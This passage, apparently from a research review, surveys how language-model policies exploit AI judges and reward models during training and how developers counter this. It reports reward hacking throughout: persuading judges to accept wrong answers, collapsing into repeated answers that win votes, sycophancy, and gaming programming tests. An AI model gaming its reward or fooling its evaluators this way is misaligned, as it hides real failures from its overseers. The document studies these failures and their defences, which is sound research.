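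Zhou also proves that voting cannot solve the problem if the judges depend on a common signal in this way. The proof covers every voting rule in which an extra "yes" can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. If an answer looks good enough for every judge to accept it, the panel accepts it under any such rule. Rewarding the policy only when all three judges agreed raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41 to 73 per cent, and that of a larger judge that had not contributed to the reward from 56 to 85 per cent.

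There is a limit to how far approval and accuracy can diverge. If a is the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers that it rejects, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning first. This left room for a gap of 80 points, and the observed gap was about 74. When the policies could reason first, they were right 76 to 88 per cent of the time and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the ones developers most want it to improve on.

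Besides having the judge commit to its own solution first, Zhou tried hiding the policy's answer completely. The judge solved the problem itself, and a program accepted the policy's answer only if it matched the judge's. The program accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of right ones, both before and after training.

The judge solves the problems independently and never reads the policy's writing, so persuasive writing cannot affect its verdict. It can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so the share of wrong answers accepted cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge solved 93 per cent of them, so the limit is 7 per cent.

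When Zhou used these hidden-answer verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But removing the errors from the reward left the policy's accuracy at mathematics essentially unchanged.

Zhou tested the version in which the judge commits first on programming tasks, to see how much it depends on the judge's own ability. The judge chose among 16 programs for each task. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap between approval and true success fell from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also requires answers that are easy to compare. Two correct essays rarely match word for word, so it is unclear how the method would extend to open-ended writing.

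Self-judging does not always lead to exploitation. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. Approval did not rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random numbers, so one successful run is weak evidence that a method is safe.

### Rewarding agreement

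A policy can also supply its own reward without acting as a judge, as in the majority-vote methods described earlier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran such training long enough to see both the benefit and the collapse.

The policy was a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, trained by sampling 32 answers per problem. On two of the three training sets, its best accuracy on separate competition problems was about the same as that of a policy trained on the true answers, and roughly twice the initial model's. On the third and hardest set, it first improved at a similar rate to the policy trained on the true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the other policy kept improving.

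The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The policy had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This wins every vote, and theorists had warned about this shortcut. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues then used the initial model's majority answers as labels and kept them fixed while the policy trained. Training was much more stable, and the policy did about as well as it had with votes that changed during the run, so continually updating the labels had added a risk of collapse for little benefit. With fixed labels, a policy that gives the same answer to every problem no longer earns full reward, because the initial model's majority answers differ between problems. The fixed labels may still be wrong, and the policy will learn those errors too.

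It also helped to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and the policy continued to improve over three passes through the data. Developers can pick these problems without knowing the answers by choosing those on which the initial model most often gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. They can also stop training when accuracy peaks. A labelled sample of 1 per cent of the training problems was enough to locate the peak, since accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set.

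The size of the training set also seemed to matter. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on 30 competition problems and tested on the same ones, accuracy levelled off but did not collapse, even though the policy's samples ended up agreeing on nearly every problem. They suggest that with so few problems, the policy can settle on an answer to each, after which every sample gets the same reward and learning stops. With a large set, the policy keeps encountering problems it has not settled, and giving the same answer to every problem is then an easier way to match the majority vote.

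### When exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to prevent collapse by rewarding variety, but they usually find the right strength by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong the incentive needs to be. In their simplest model, the policy chooses among n answers to one problem. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, while a term of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all answers equal probability. There are three regimes:

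- If c is below 1/n, the policy ends up favouring one answer.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on where it starts.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. Suppose one answer starts with probability M and the others share the rest equally. In the middle regime, the policy avoids committing to the leading answer if M is below one half and c exceeds nM(1 − M)/(n − 1). This threshold is about 0.18 if the leading answer starts at 20 per cent and 0.27 if it starts at 40 per cent. A collapse is therefore easier to prevent early, before one answer has gained much of a lead. The boundaries are several times higher for a majority-vote reward, so a value of c that works for one kind of agreement may fail for another.

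Hwang and Hwang also analyse a bonus for rare answers. An answer that appears N times among G samples earns an extra −c·ln(N/G). Consider a policy close to collapse, with G − 1 samples giving the leading answer and one giving something else. The leading answer earns 1 for winning the vote plus a bonus of c·ln(G/(G − 1)), and the odd one out earns only its bonus, c·ln(G). The odd answer comes out ahead when

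c > 1 / ln(G − 1)

The threshold is 0.514 for groups of eight. GRPO, a common training algorithm, then divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If developers add the bonus after this step, it has to be two to three times as strong.

The experiment used 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the initial model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. A problem counted as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95 per cent of the samples, excluding problems that were close to that threshold at the start. Without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of problems had collapsed after 200 steps. With a bonus of strength 0.6 added before the division, at most 2 per cent had. With the same bonus added after the division, 62 to 77 per cent had, which is similar to the result without a bonus.

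Preventing collapse did not improve the typical answer. With the bonus in the right place, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71 per cent of problems, compared with 56 per cent without it. But a single sample was correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without the bonus and 35 per cent before training. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 samples, its choice was correct on 57 per cent of problems with the bonus and 53 per cent without it. Picking from the untrained model's samples gave a better result than either, at 60 per cent.

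An incentive that treats all answers alike also cannot correct a wrong majority answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model of a single problem, such an incentive leaves the ranking of answers by probability unchanged. It can keep the right answer among the samples, but moving that answer to the top still requires a signal that distinguishes right from wrong.

### The theoretical case for self-rewarding

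*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach a more optimistic conclusion. It analyses a policy that trains in rounds, where the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to it. In each round the policy maximises this reward while a penalty keeps it close to its previous version. The paper proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round, and that the influence of a poor starting policy fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

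A single round of self-rewarding training can fail if the policy initially gives even its most likely responses too little probability. Fu and colleagues measure this with a condition number, the average of 1/P, where P is the probability of the policy's most likely response to a prompt. The condition number is 2 if P is always 0.5, and 1,000 if P is always 0.001. They show that when it is about as large as the number of samples, in some cases any self-rewarding method has a substantial chance of failing after one round. Further rounds overcome this because each one tends to increase P.

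These results assume that the model can represent the ideal policy for its training objective. They also assume that its most likely response to each prompt keeps at least some minimum probability in every round and stays ahead of the next most likely response by a fixed margin. Fu and colleagues describe these conditions as standard in this kind of theory, but they would be hard to confirm for a large language model during training.

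The definition of success matters more than the assumptions. For the single-round result, a policy fails on a prompt if it gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less, whether or not that response is correct.

If the reward and the penalty have equal weight, an ideal round of training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A policy that starts with 60 per cent on one response and 40 per cent on another moves to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent on the first response in three rounds. This happens whether the first response is right or wrong. A policy that was certain to give the same response to every prompt would have a condition number of 1, the best possible value.

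The theorem is therefore compatible with the collapses in the experiments. It explains how self-rewarding can make a policy reliably give the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability. This helps when that answer is usually right, and it fits the early gains that Shafayat and colleagues found.

### Showing the judge some true answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested how few known correct answers are enough to keep a policy that judges its own work training towards correct solutions. A policy with 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. The same model then read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

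Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers. Zhou's policy had not improved at all on similar problems. A likely reason is that Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning before it answered, whereas the policy here could write out full solutions, so training could bring out an ability the model already had.

At first it made little difference whether the judge was trained along with the policy or frozen at its initial weights. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic and unrelated to the problem, with the final answer repeated many times or described as the only logical conclusion. Some frozen judges from other model families also led to a decline after an initial peak, so freezing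 the judge was not a reliable safeguard.

Averaging the rewards from the changing judge and three frozen models smoothed the reward, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. This agrees with Zhou's finding that a policy can learn to persuade several judges at once.

Rentschler and Roberts then inserted the true answer into the judge's prompt, but not the policy's, for a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when the judge had true answers for 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1 per cent. They attribute this to a few verifiable cases anchoring the judge's standard for a correct answer.

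The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose the judge gives a persuasive but wrong solution a "Yes" probability of 99 per cent when it hasn't seen the true answer and 1 per cent when it has. The rewards are then −0.01 and −4.6. Even if the judge sees the true answer on only 1 per cent of problems, those problems account for over 80 per cent of the reward that such solutions lose. Since the policy cannot identify these problems, it can avoid the loss only by giving correct solutions. A reward that counted "Yes" verdicts would penalise the same errors much less, so showing the judge the answer on 1 per cent of problems might not be enough.

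## Experiments in which the judge is retrained on outside labels

Rentschler and Roberts kept training stable by showing the judge some true answers while it scored. Developers can also retrain the judge on outside labels, so that it learns from its mistakes on the policy's latest responses. This is the main argument for training language models jointly with their judges, and several experiments support it. But even accurate labels don't help if the judge learns from the wrong examples or if its training rewards the wrong behaviour.

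### Why a fixed judge falls behind

A reward model usually learns from the initial policy's responses, and it becomes less reliable as training makes the policy's responses less like those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this shift causes over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. It also argues that even unlimited data from the initial policy may not lead to the best policy.

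The paper's remedy is to retrain the judge on the old labels alone, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write than the initial policy was. If the initial policy wrote a response 1 per cent of the time and the current policy writes it 20 per cent of the time, its label counts about 20 times as much. If the initial policy never wrote a response, there is no label to reweight, so this method cannot directly correct the judge's mistakes about that response.

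*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on fresh labels as a game between two players. One player fits the reward model to all the human data collected so far. The other trains a policy to score as highly as possible under that model, which tends to expose the model's errors. New labels on the policy's responses can then correct those errors.

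Retraining the judge corrects an error only if the outside labels don't contain the same error. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a run in which a policy exploited a frozen reward model. The predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. Updating the reward model would not have solved the problem because, as the paper points out, the model would have learned the flaw in the rewards it was trained on.

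### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers repeat the whole process several times. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human annotators. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

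1. The current policy writes pairs of responses to a set of 1,000 instructions.
2. The large model picks the better response in each pair.
3. A new small reward model learns from these comparisons.
4. The policy trains against the small model for 6,000 steps.

Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the large model's scores turned negative for policies that had moved far from their starting point. In the fourth round, scores were still positive for policies that had moved equally far, provided each round of training had restarted from the initial policy.

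The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together. By the fourth round, this gave it 4,000 comparisons, rather than the 1,000 from the latest round alone. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons reduce over-optimisation, so part of the advantage may come from the larger dataset. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy, which would have separated the effect of having more data from the effect of collecting it over several rounds.

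The source of the data also seems to matter. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than in the first round. Mixing old and new comparisons while keeping the total at 1,000 worked slightly better.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Resetting the policy to its initial version each time was the most reliable option. When the policy instead continued from where the last round had ended, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its responses had become less varied, so later training had few different responses to learn from, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but could not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.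 These results show that a better judge does not necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods did better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling all the data.

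Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every setting, and most methods gained little after the third. The average scores from the small and large models moved closer together with each round. But within each round, the distributions of their scores diverged again once the policy's responses were very different from those in the reward model's training data.

The 7-billion-parameter model both labelled the training data and scored the finished policies, so it was not a fully hidden reference. The narrowing gap shows that the small reward model learned to imitate the large one, but not whether people would have preferred the responses. It also cannot reveal errors that the two models share.

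It is also unclear whether repeated retraining would ever produce a stable reward model, meaning one that does not change when developers train a policy against it and then retrain it on that policy's responses. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in what the policy writes. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. For example, if two responses score 0.50 and 0.51, lowering the second score by 0.02 can make the policy switch completely from the second response to the first.

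Even a stable reward model can still underrate responses that its policy never writes, because those responses never get labels.

### Cooper: a correction at every step

Wolf and colleagues updated the judge once per round. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update it at every training step, on mathematics problems with known answers. Their judge has 1.5 billion parameters and sees the problem, the known answer and the policy's response. They first trained it on about 59,000 responses that a rule-based program and a language model had labelled the same way. Each step of joint training then proceeds as follows:

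1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the judge scores them, and the policy trains on the scores.
2. The rule-based program looks for responses whose final answer matches the known one. One of these, chosen at random, becomes the positive example.
3. A second language model rewrites the positive example into a plausible but wrong solution, which becomes the negative example.
4. The program checks the negative example. If it accepts the answer as correct, the second model tries again.
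5. The judge trains to score the positive example above the negative one. If there is no usable pair for a problem, the judge skips it.

The method relies on the program rarely accepting wrong responses, even though it rejects many correct ones. On a benchmark of labelled responses, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, a precision of 96 per cent. But there were 549 correct responses in total, so its recall was only 63 per cent. It often failed to recognise a right answer in an unusual format. Its high precision makes it a good source of positive examples, while the judge can give credit to correct responses that the program would reject.

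The program is much less reliable for checking negatives. On the same benchmark, 204 of the 738 responses it rejected (28 per cent) were correct. The share of mislabelled negatives in Cooper is probably lower, because the second model is told to make the solution wrong, but Hong and colleagues do not report it.

They trained two small policies and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

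| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The Qwen averages in the first two rows are recalculated from the individual benchmark results, because the published averages do not match those results. The difference is large for the fixed judge, whose published average is 38.9 per cent.

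With the fixed judge, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum around step 120 and accuracy on a test set collapsed, whereas with Cooper the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Updating the judge therefore seems to have prevented severe exploitation in both models. However, the rule-based program, which uses no judge, came within half a percentage point of Cooper, and Hong and colleagues do not say how much the results vary between runs.

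They also tested the judge on a fixed benchmark throughout training. Its accuracy stayed close to 89.7 per cent, so the updates evidently did not damage it. But the frozen judge had scored 89.4 per cent on the same benchmark, which therefore could not detect the weakness the policy exploited in that judge. Huang and colleagues' fixed test of a mathematics judge had the same problem.

### Can invented errors correct real ones?

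Cooper's negative examples come from a copy of the model as it was before training, which rewrites correct solutions, rather than from the policy. Suppose the policy starts producing a kind of nonsense that the judge scores highly. The nonsense never becomes a positive example, because the rule-based program rejects it, or a negative example, because the copy writes only plausible-looking solutions. The judge is therefore never trained directly on the nonsense, and its score for the nonsense can fall only as a side effect of other updates.

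Such side effects may have been enough here. Each pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, which may teach the judge to compare every response more carefully with the known answer. Constant updates may also have changed the judge so often that a trick stopped working before the policy had fully learned it. The experiments by Hong and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations.

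Another risk is that the judge could learn to recognise the policy's style instead of correctness, because the current policy generates every positive example and a copy of the starting model generates every negative one. The two styles would become easier to tell apart as the policy moved away from its starting point. A judge that relied on style would then give high scores to everything the policy generated. The steady reward and benchmark accuracy suggest that this did not happen in Cooper, but a longer run might be more vulnerable.

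A more direct method would use the policy's own high-scoring errors as negatives. The rule-based program could not identify them reliably, but the language model that helped label the initial data might. On the benchmark, only 6 of the 497 responses the language model rejected were correct. Training one judge on invented negatives and another on the policy's real errors, with the same number of examples, would show how much the source of the negatives matters.

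### Frozen and updated verifiers

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, made a direct comparison between a frozen and an updated verifier in June 2026. They used no outside labels, so their results show what updating can achieve without them. One model with 4 billion parameters both solved mathematics problems and checked its answers. How it chose a label depended on how far its sampled answers agreed:

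- If at least 60 per cent agreed, the majority answer became the label and trained both the solver and the verifier.
- If 40 to 60 per cent agreed, the majority answer trained only the solver.
- If fewer than 40 per cent agreed, the verifier checked the five most common answers eight times each. The label was the most common answer that passed more than half of its checks. If none passed, the model skipped the problem.

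The verifier is meant to learn from easy problems, where the majority answer is usually right, and then help with hard ones, where it often isn't. As the solver changed, a frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35 per cent, while updating the verifier reduced the error rate to what Li and colleagues describe as negligible. On a set of recent competition problems, single answers were correct 9.8 per cent of the time with the frozen verifier and 18.2 per cent with the updated one. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 rose from 28.8 to 47.0 per cent. Freezing the verifier also gave worse results on the other four benchmarks they compared.

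The low error rate should be treated with some caution. In another measurement, the updated verifier had a "false positive ratio" of about 0.6. The ratio is not defined, but if it is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the verifier was still missing most of them. The labels were also only about 70 per cent accurate by the end of training.

Training on outside labels, here the true answers, still gave the most accurate single answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model was right 45.6 per cent of the time after that training, 42.5 per cent after training with Li and colleagues' method, and 32.7 per cent after ordinary majority-vote training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model's answers would agree and be mostly right on few problems, so its verifier would have little reliable data to learn from.

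Updating a verifier on such labels can also fail completely. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports that a verifier trained on majority-vote labels came to reject nearly all answers, both correct and wrong. Imbalanced data may explain this. If 80 per cent of the examples are labelled "wrong", a verifier that always outputs "wrong" matches 80 per cent of the labels without evaluating any answers. Using equal numbers of each label lowers this to 50 per cent. The successful version of the method balanced the labels but also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

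### When true labels are not enough

Accurate labels do not rule out collapses of this kind. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The model received one reward for writing programs that passed a set of correctness tests, and a separate reward for giving scores that agreed with the test results. Unlike in the self-judging experiments by Dash and colleagues, a high score from the judge did not increase the reward for writing a program. But the same weights served both roles, so training in one could affect the other.

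The first problem that Singh and colleagues describe is a judge that gives every program a middling score. Let v be the judge's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not. A natural reward for the judge is 1 − |v − y|. If the judge believes that a program is correct with probability p, its expected reward is

pv + (1 − p)(1 − v)

When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever the score. A judge that cannot yet distinguish good programs from bad ones therefore loses nothing by always answering 0.5, and that answer always earns at least half the full reward. Such a judge is useless for choosing between programs, even though every label it trained on was correct.

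The fix is to give the judge a reward only when its score is within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then always gets zero reward. An uninformed guess of 0 or 1 still gets 0.5 on average, so the judge does better by choosing 0 or 1, and better still by learning which programs are correct. In a version of the experiment where the judge scored programs one at a time, leaving out this threshold also caused the model's programming ability to collapse.

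However, the threshold doesn't make the scores good measures of confidence. A judge that is 60 per cent sure a program is correct gets the most reward on average by giving it a score of 1. Its scores may help to rank programs, but developers should not read them as probabilities.

The second problem, which Singh and colleagues warn about, is that the model may drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong programs, which fail the tests but are easy to judge. If both programs in a pair are wrong, the judge earns the full reward by scoring both at 0, and this is easiest when they are empty. The model gets no direct reward for writing programs that are easy to judge, so any such drift presumably comes through the weights shared between writing and judging. Singh and colleagues do not report how often it occurred.

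Their fix is to train the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. A model that writes only empty programs then earns no reward for judging them. But the judge also gets no practice at comparing two wrong programs, which it often has to do on hard problems. If only one of 16 programs is correct, 105 of the 120 possible pairs contain two wrong ones.

With both fixes, the model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than one trained only to write programs, across three benchmarks. Singh and colleagues also trained a judge on the initial model's programs. Both judges learned from true test results, but the one trained on the current model's programs chose better among that model's programs on every benchmark. This is fairly direct evidence that training on the policy's new outputs improves a judge, even when the labels are equally accurate.

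### An auditor with an opposing goal

Another approach is to freeze the reward model and train a second system to find its errors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. In the first, an attacker learns to write responses that earn high rewards without being caught by an auditor, which learns to detect them from the reward model's internal activity. As in prover-verifier games, the two have opposed goals, so each gives the other harder examples to learn from.

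The auditor's examples of genuine quality are responses that people preferred and that the researchers also check against measures of the task. Its examples of exploitation come from the attacker. Some of the attacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so a filter selects those that score suspiciously high and differ from rejected responses in ways that preferred responses usually don't. The positive labels therefore come from outside, while the negative labels depend on a calculation from the reward model.

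In the second stage, the auditor is frozen and an ordinary policy trains on a reduced reward:

reward = reward model's score × Aᵞ

Here A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severely the reward is reduced. With γ = 2, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, while one rated 0.21 keeps about 4 per cent.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model once on the attacker's responses and then trained a policy against it. This tests whether the same data would work as well without an auditor. The table gives their results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means writing a program that passes the tests without solving the task.

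| Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programming tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining removed much of the exploitation but also much of the gain in helpfulness. The auditor reduced exploitation further and kept nearly all of that gain. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time repair that the policy can eventually get around, while the auditor checks every response. But the auditor is also frozen during this stage, so a policy might learn to get around it too. Gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. The comparison involved only one round of retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvement over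 several.

The first stage gives another reason to keep old data. The auditor trains partly on a store of attacks it had previously missed. When Beigi and colleagues cut the store from 1,000 responses to 250, gaming by the final policy rose from 18.4 to 25.0 per cent. An auditor trained only on the latest attacks may lose the ability to detect earlier ones.

This auditor would be difficult to combine with a reward model that changes during training, because the auditor reads the reward model's internal activity, which each update would alter. Beigi and colleagues list joint updating as a case where their method may not apply.

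### How the studies differ

The table compares the five main studies. All but Wolf and colleagues measured the final policy on benchmarks that did not supply its reward.

| Study | Source of the judge's labels | Who benefits from a high score | When the judge is updated | Hidden reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | A larger reward model | The policy | Once per round, for four rounds | No, the larger model both labels and evaluates |
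| Hong and colleagues | A rule-based program for positives, a second language model for negatives | The policy | Every training step | Yes, accuracy on separate problems |
| Li and colleagues | The model's own majority votes and verdicts | The answer that passes, which may become the solver's label | Throughout training, except on problems with middling agreement | Yes, accuracy on separate problems |
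| Singh and colleagues | Program tests | Neither role, since both earn rewards according to the tests | Throughout training, when a suitable pair exists | Yes, separate programming problems |
| Beigi and colleagues | Human preferences for positives, filtered attacks for negatives | The attacker and later the policy, but not the auditor | The auditor during the first stage only, the reward model never | Mostly, though task measures also help select the auditor's positive examples |

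None of these judges is rewarded simply for giving high scores, which removes the most direct way for training to produce a judge that approves everything. The studies differ in so many other ways that comparing their results cannot show which choice matters most.

Egashira and colleagues provide some separate evidence on how often outside information is needed. They alternated between a faulty judge and one that was always right. When progress would have stalled under the faulty judge alone, using the correct judge at every tenth step mostly solved the problem. When accuracy would have collapsed, using the correct judge at every tenth step only delayed the collapse slightly, but using it at every second step prevented it. By then the faulty judge was accepting every response, so the policy learned only from the correct judge's steps. These experiments switched between judges and did not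 retrain the faulty one, so they do not directly show how often a judge needs new labels.

Updating the auditor more often does not always reduce gaming. Beigi and colleagues varied the number of attacker updates per auditor update, and the final policy's gaming rate was 24.1 per cent with three, 18.4 per cent with five and 22.2 per cent with ten. They suggest that an auditor that improves too quickly gives the attacker little useful signal, while one that improves too slowly misses new exploits.

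## Reports from AI developers and a survey of robot verifiers

Researchers ran the comparisons of fixed and updated judges on small models to find out what updating does. Companies that train large models together with their judges mainly want a better model, and they choose which results to publish. Reports from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, describe where the judge's labels came from, but neither compares the updated judge with a fixed one.

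### A verifier that labels its own training data

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a language model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. A model can reach a correct final answer through invalid reasoning, and many problems require a proof rather than a final answer. The team therefore trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

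Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with an existing model and asked mathematicians to score a sample. These scores were the verifier's first training labels, and its reward was one minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's. Singh and colleagues had warned that a judge trained on this kind of reward may give everything a middling score. Shao and colleagues describe a different weakness. Because the reward depended only on the score, the verifier could score a flawed proof correctly while citing flaws that weren't there.

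Shao and colleagues addressed this with a meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws the verifier lists exist and justify its score. They trained the meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. But the verifier was trained to raise this rating, so part of the increase could come from errors in the meta-verifier. New ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence of improvement.

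Each round of training began with the verifier. The generator, which writes the proofs, then started from the verifier's weights and trained to earn high scores from it. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment. For responses in the required format, the total was

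reward = 0.76·v + 0.24·(1 − |g − v|)·m

where v is the verifier's score for the proof, g is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of its self-assessment.

If the verifier's score v is 0, a generator that accurately reports the flaws in its proof earns 0.24, and one that rates the proof correct earns nothing. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and v is 1, the generator earns the full reward for rating the proof correct and only 0.76 for rating it 0. The formula therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as rewarding honesty only when the verifier is right.

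As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and mathematicians needed longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, repeated meta-verification decides by majority whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this test, that score becomes the proof's label.
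4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to mathematicians or are left out.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It works well for flaws that the verifier finds some of the time. If each analysis has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it about 0.1 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 1 per cent, they will all miss it 53 per cent of the time. A flaw that the verifier never finds always gets through, and the resulting label of 1 trains the next verifier to accept it. Shao and colleagues say that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

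The best independent evidence comes from three mathematics contests. The final model both wrote and checked the proofs. For each problem, it kept a pool of candidate proofs and repeatedly revised the 64 with the highest scores, until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs and gave full marks on 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition.

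This is a demanding test of the model's checking, because a search for high scores would also find flawed proofs that the model overrates. The proofs for all 20 solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other four problems the model typically identified the real flaws in its own work. Even if all 20 acceptances were correct, the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

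Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat two competitors on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school contest. This comparison is weaker evidence because their own verifier graded the models, and only their generator had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

### A critic that learns from mathematics and judges writing

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes joint training on tasks such as creative writing, where experts may disagree about what is good. The model acts as its own critic by comparing its responses in pairs and ranking them using rubrics, some general and some that people wrote for particular kinds of prompt.

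The developers first trained the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating it on the policy's latest responses to tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics and programming. They expected this to improve its judgement on subjective tasks as well.

The critic therefore receives outside labels on current responses, but only for some kinds of task. Suppose the critic gives higher scores to stories full of elaborate metaphors, and the policy learns to write them. Labels on mathematics problems would not correct this bias, because solutions to equations contain no metaphors. Testing would be needed to show whether accuracy in mathematics carries over to judging stories, and the report's description of the critic gives no accuracy figures for either.

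The developers took precautions against exploitation. Fixed rules forbid responses that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good answers. In training on complex instructions, the developers also use a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have met a requirement.

The developers acknowledge that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty", because the rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. They do not say how often this happens. More labels from mathematics would not necessarily help, because a program that checks the final answer gives the same result whether or not the response expresses doubt.

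In July 2025, the finished model ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. This is an outside measure of the model, but the rank depended on much more than the model's critic, and voters may share the critic's preference for confident answers.

### When a training target serves as evidence

The rating that rose from 0.85 to 0.96 at DeepSeek was both a training target and a measure of success. Google has published an example of how misleading such a measure can be, from a run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). A model may mention in its CoT that it is hacking the reward, which means exploiting the reward's flaws.

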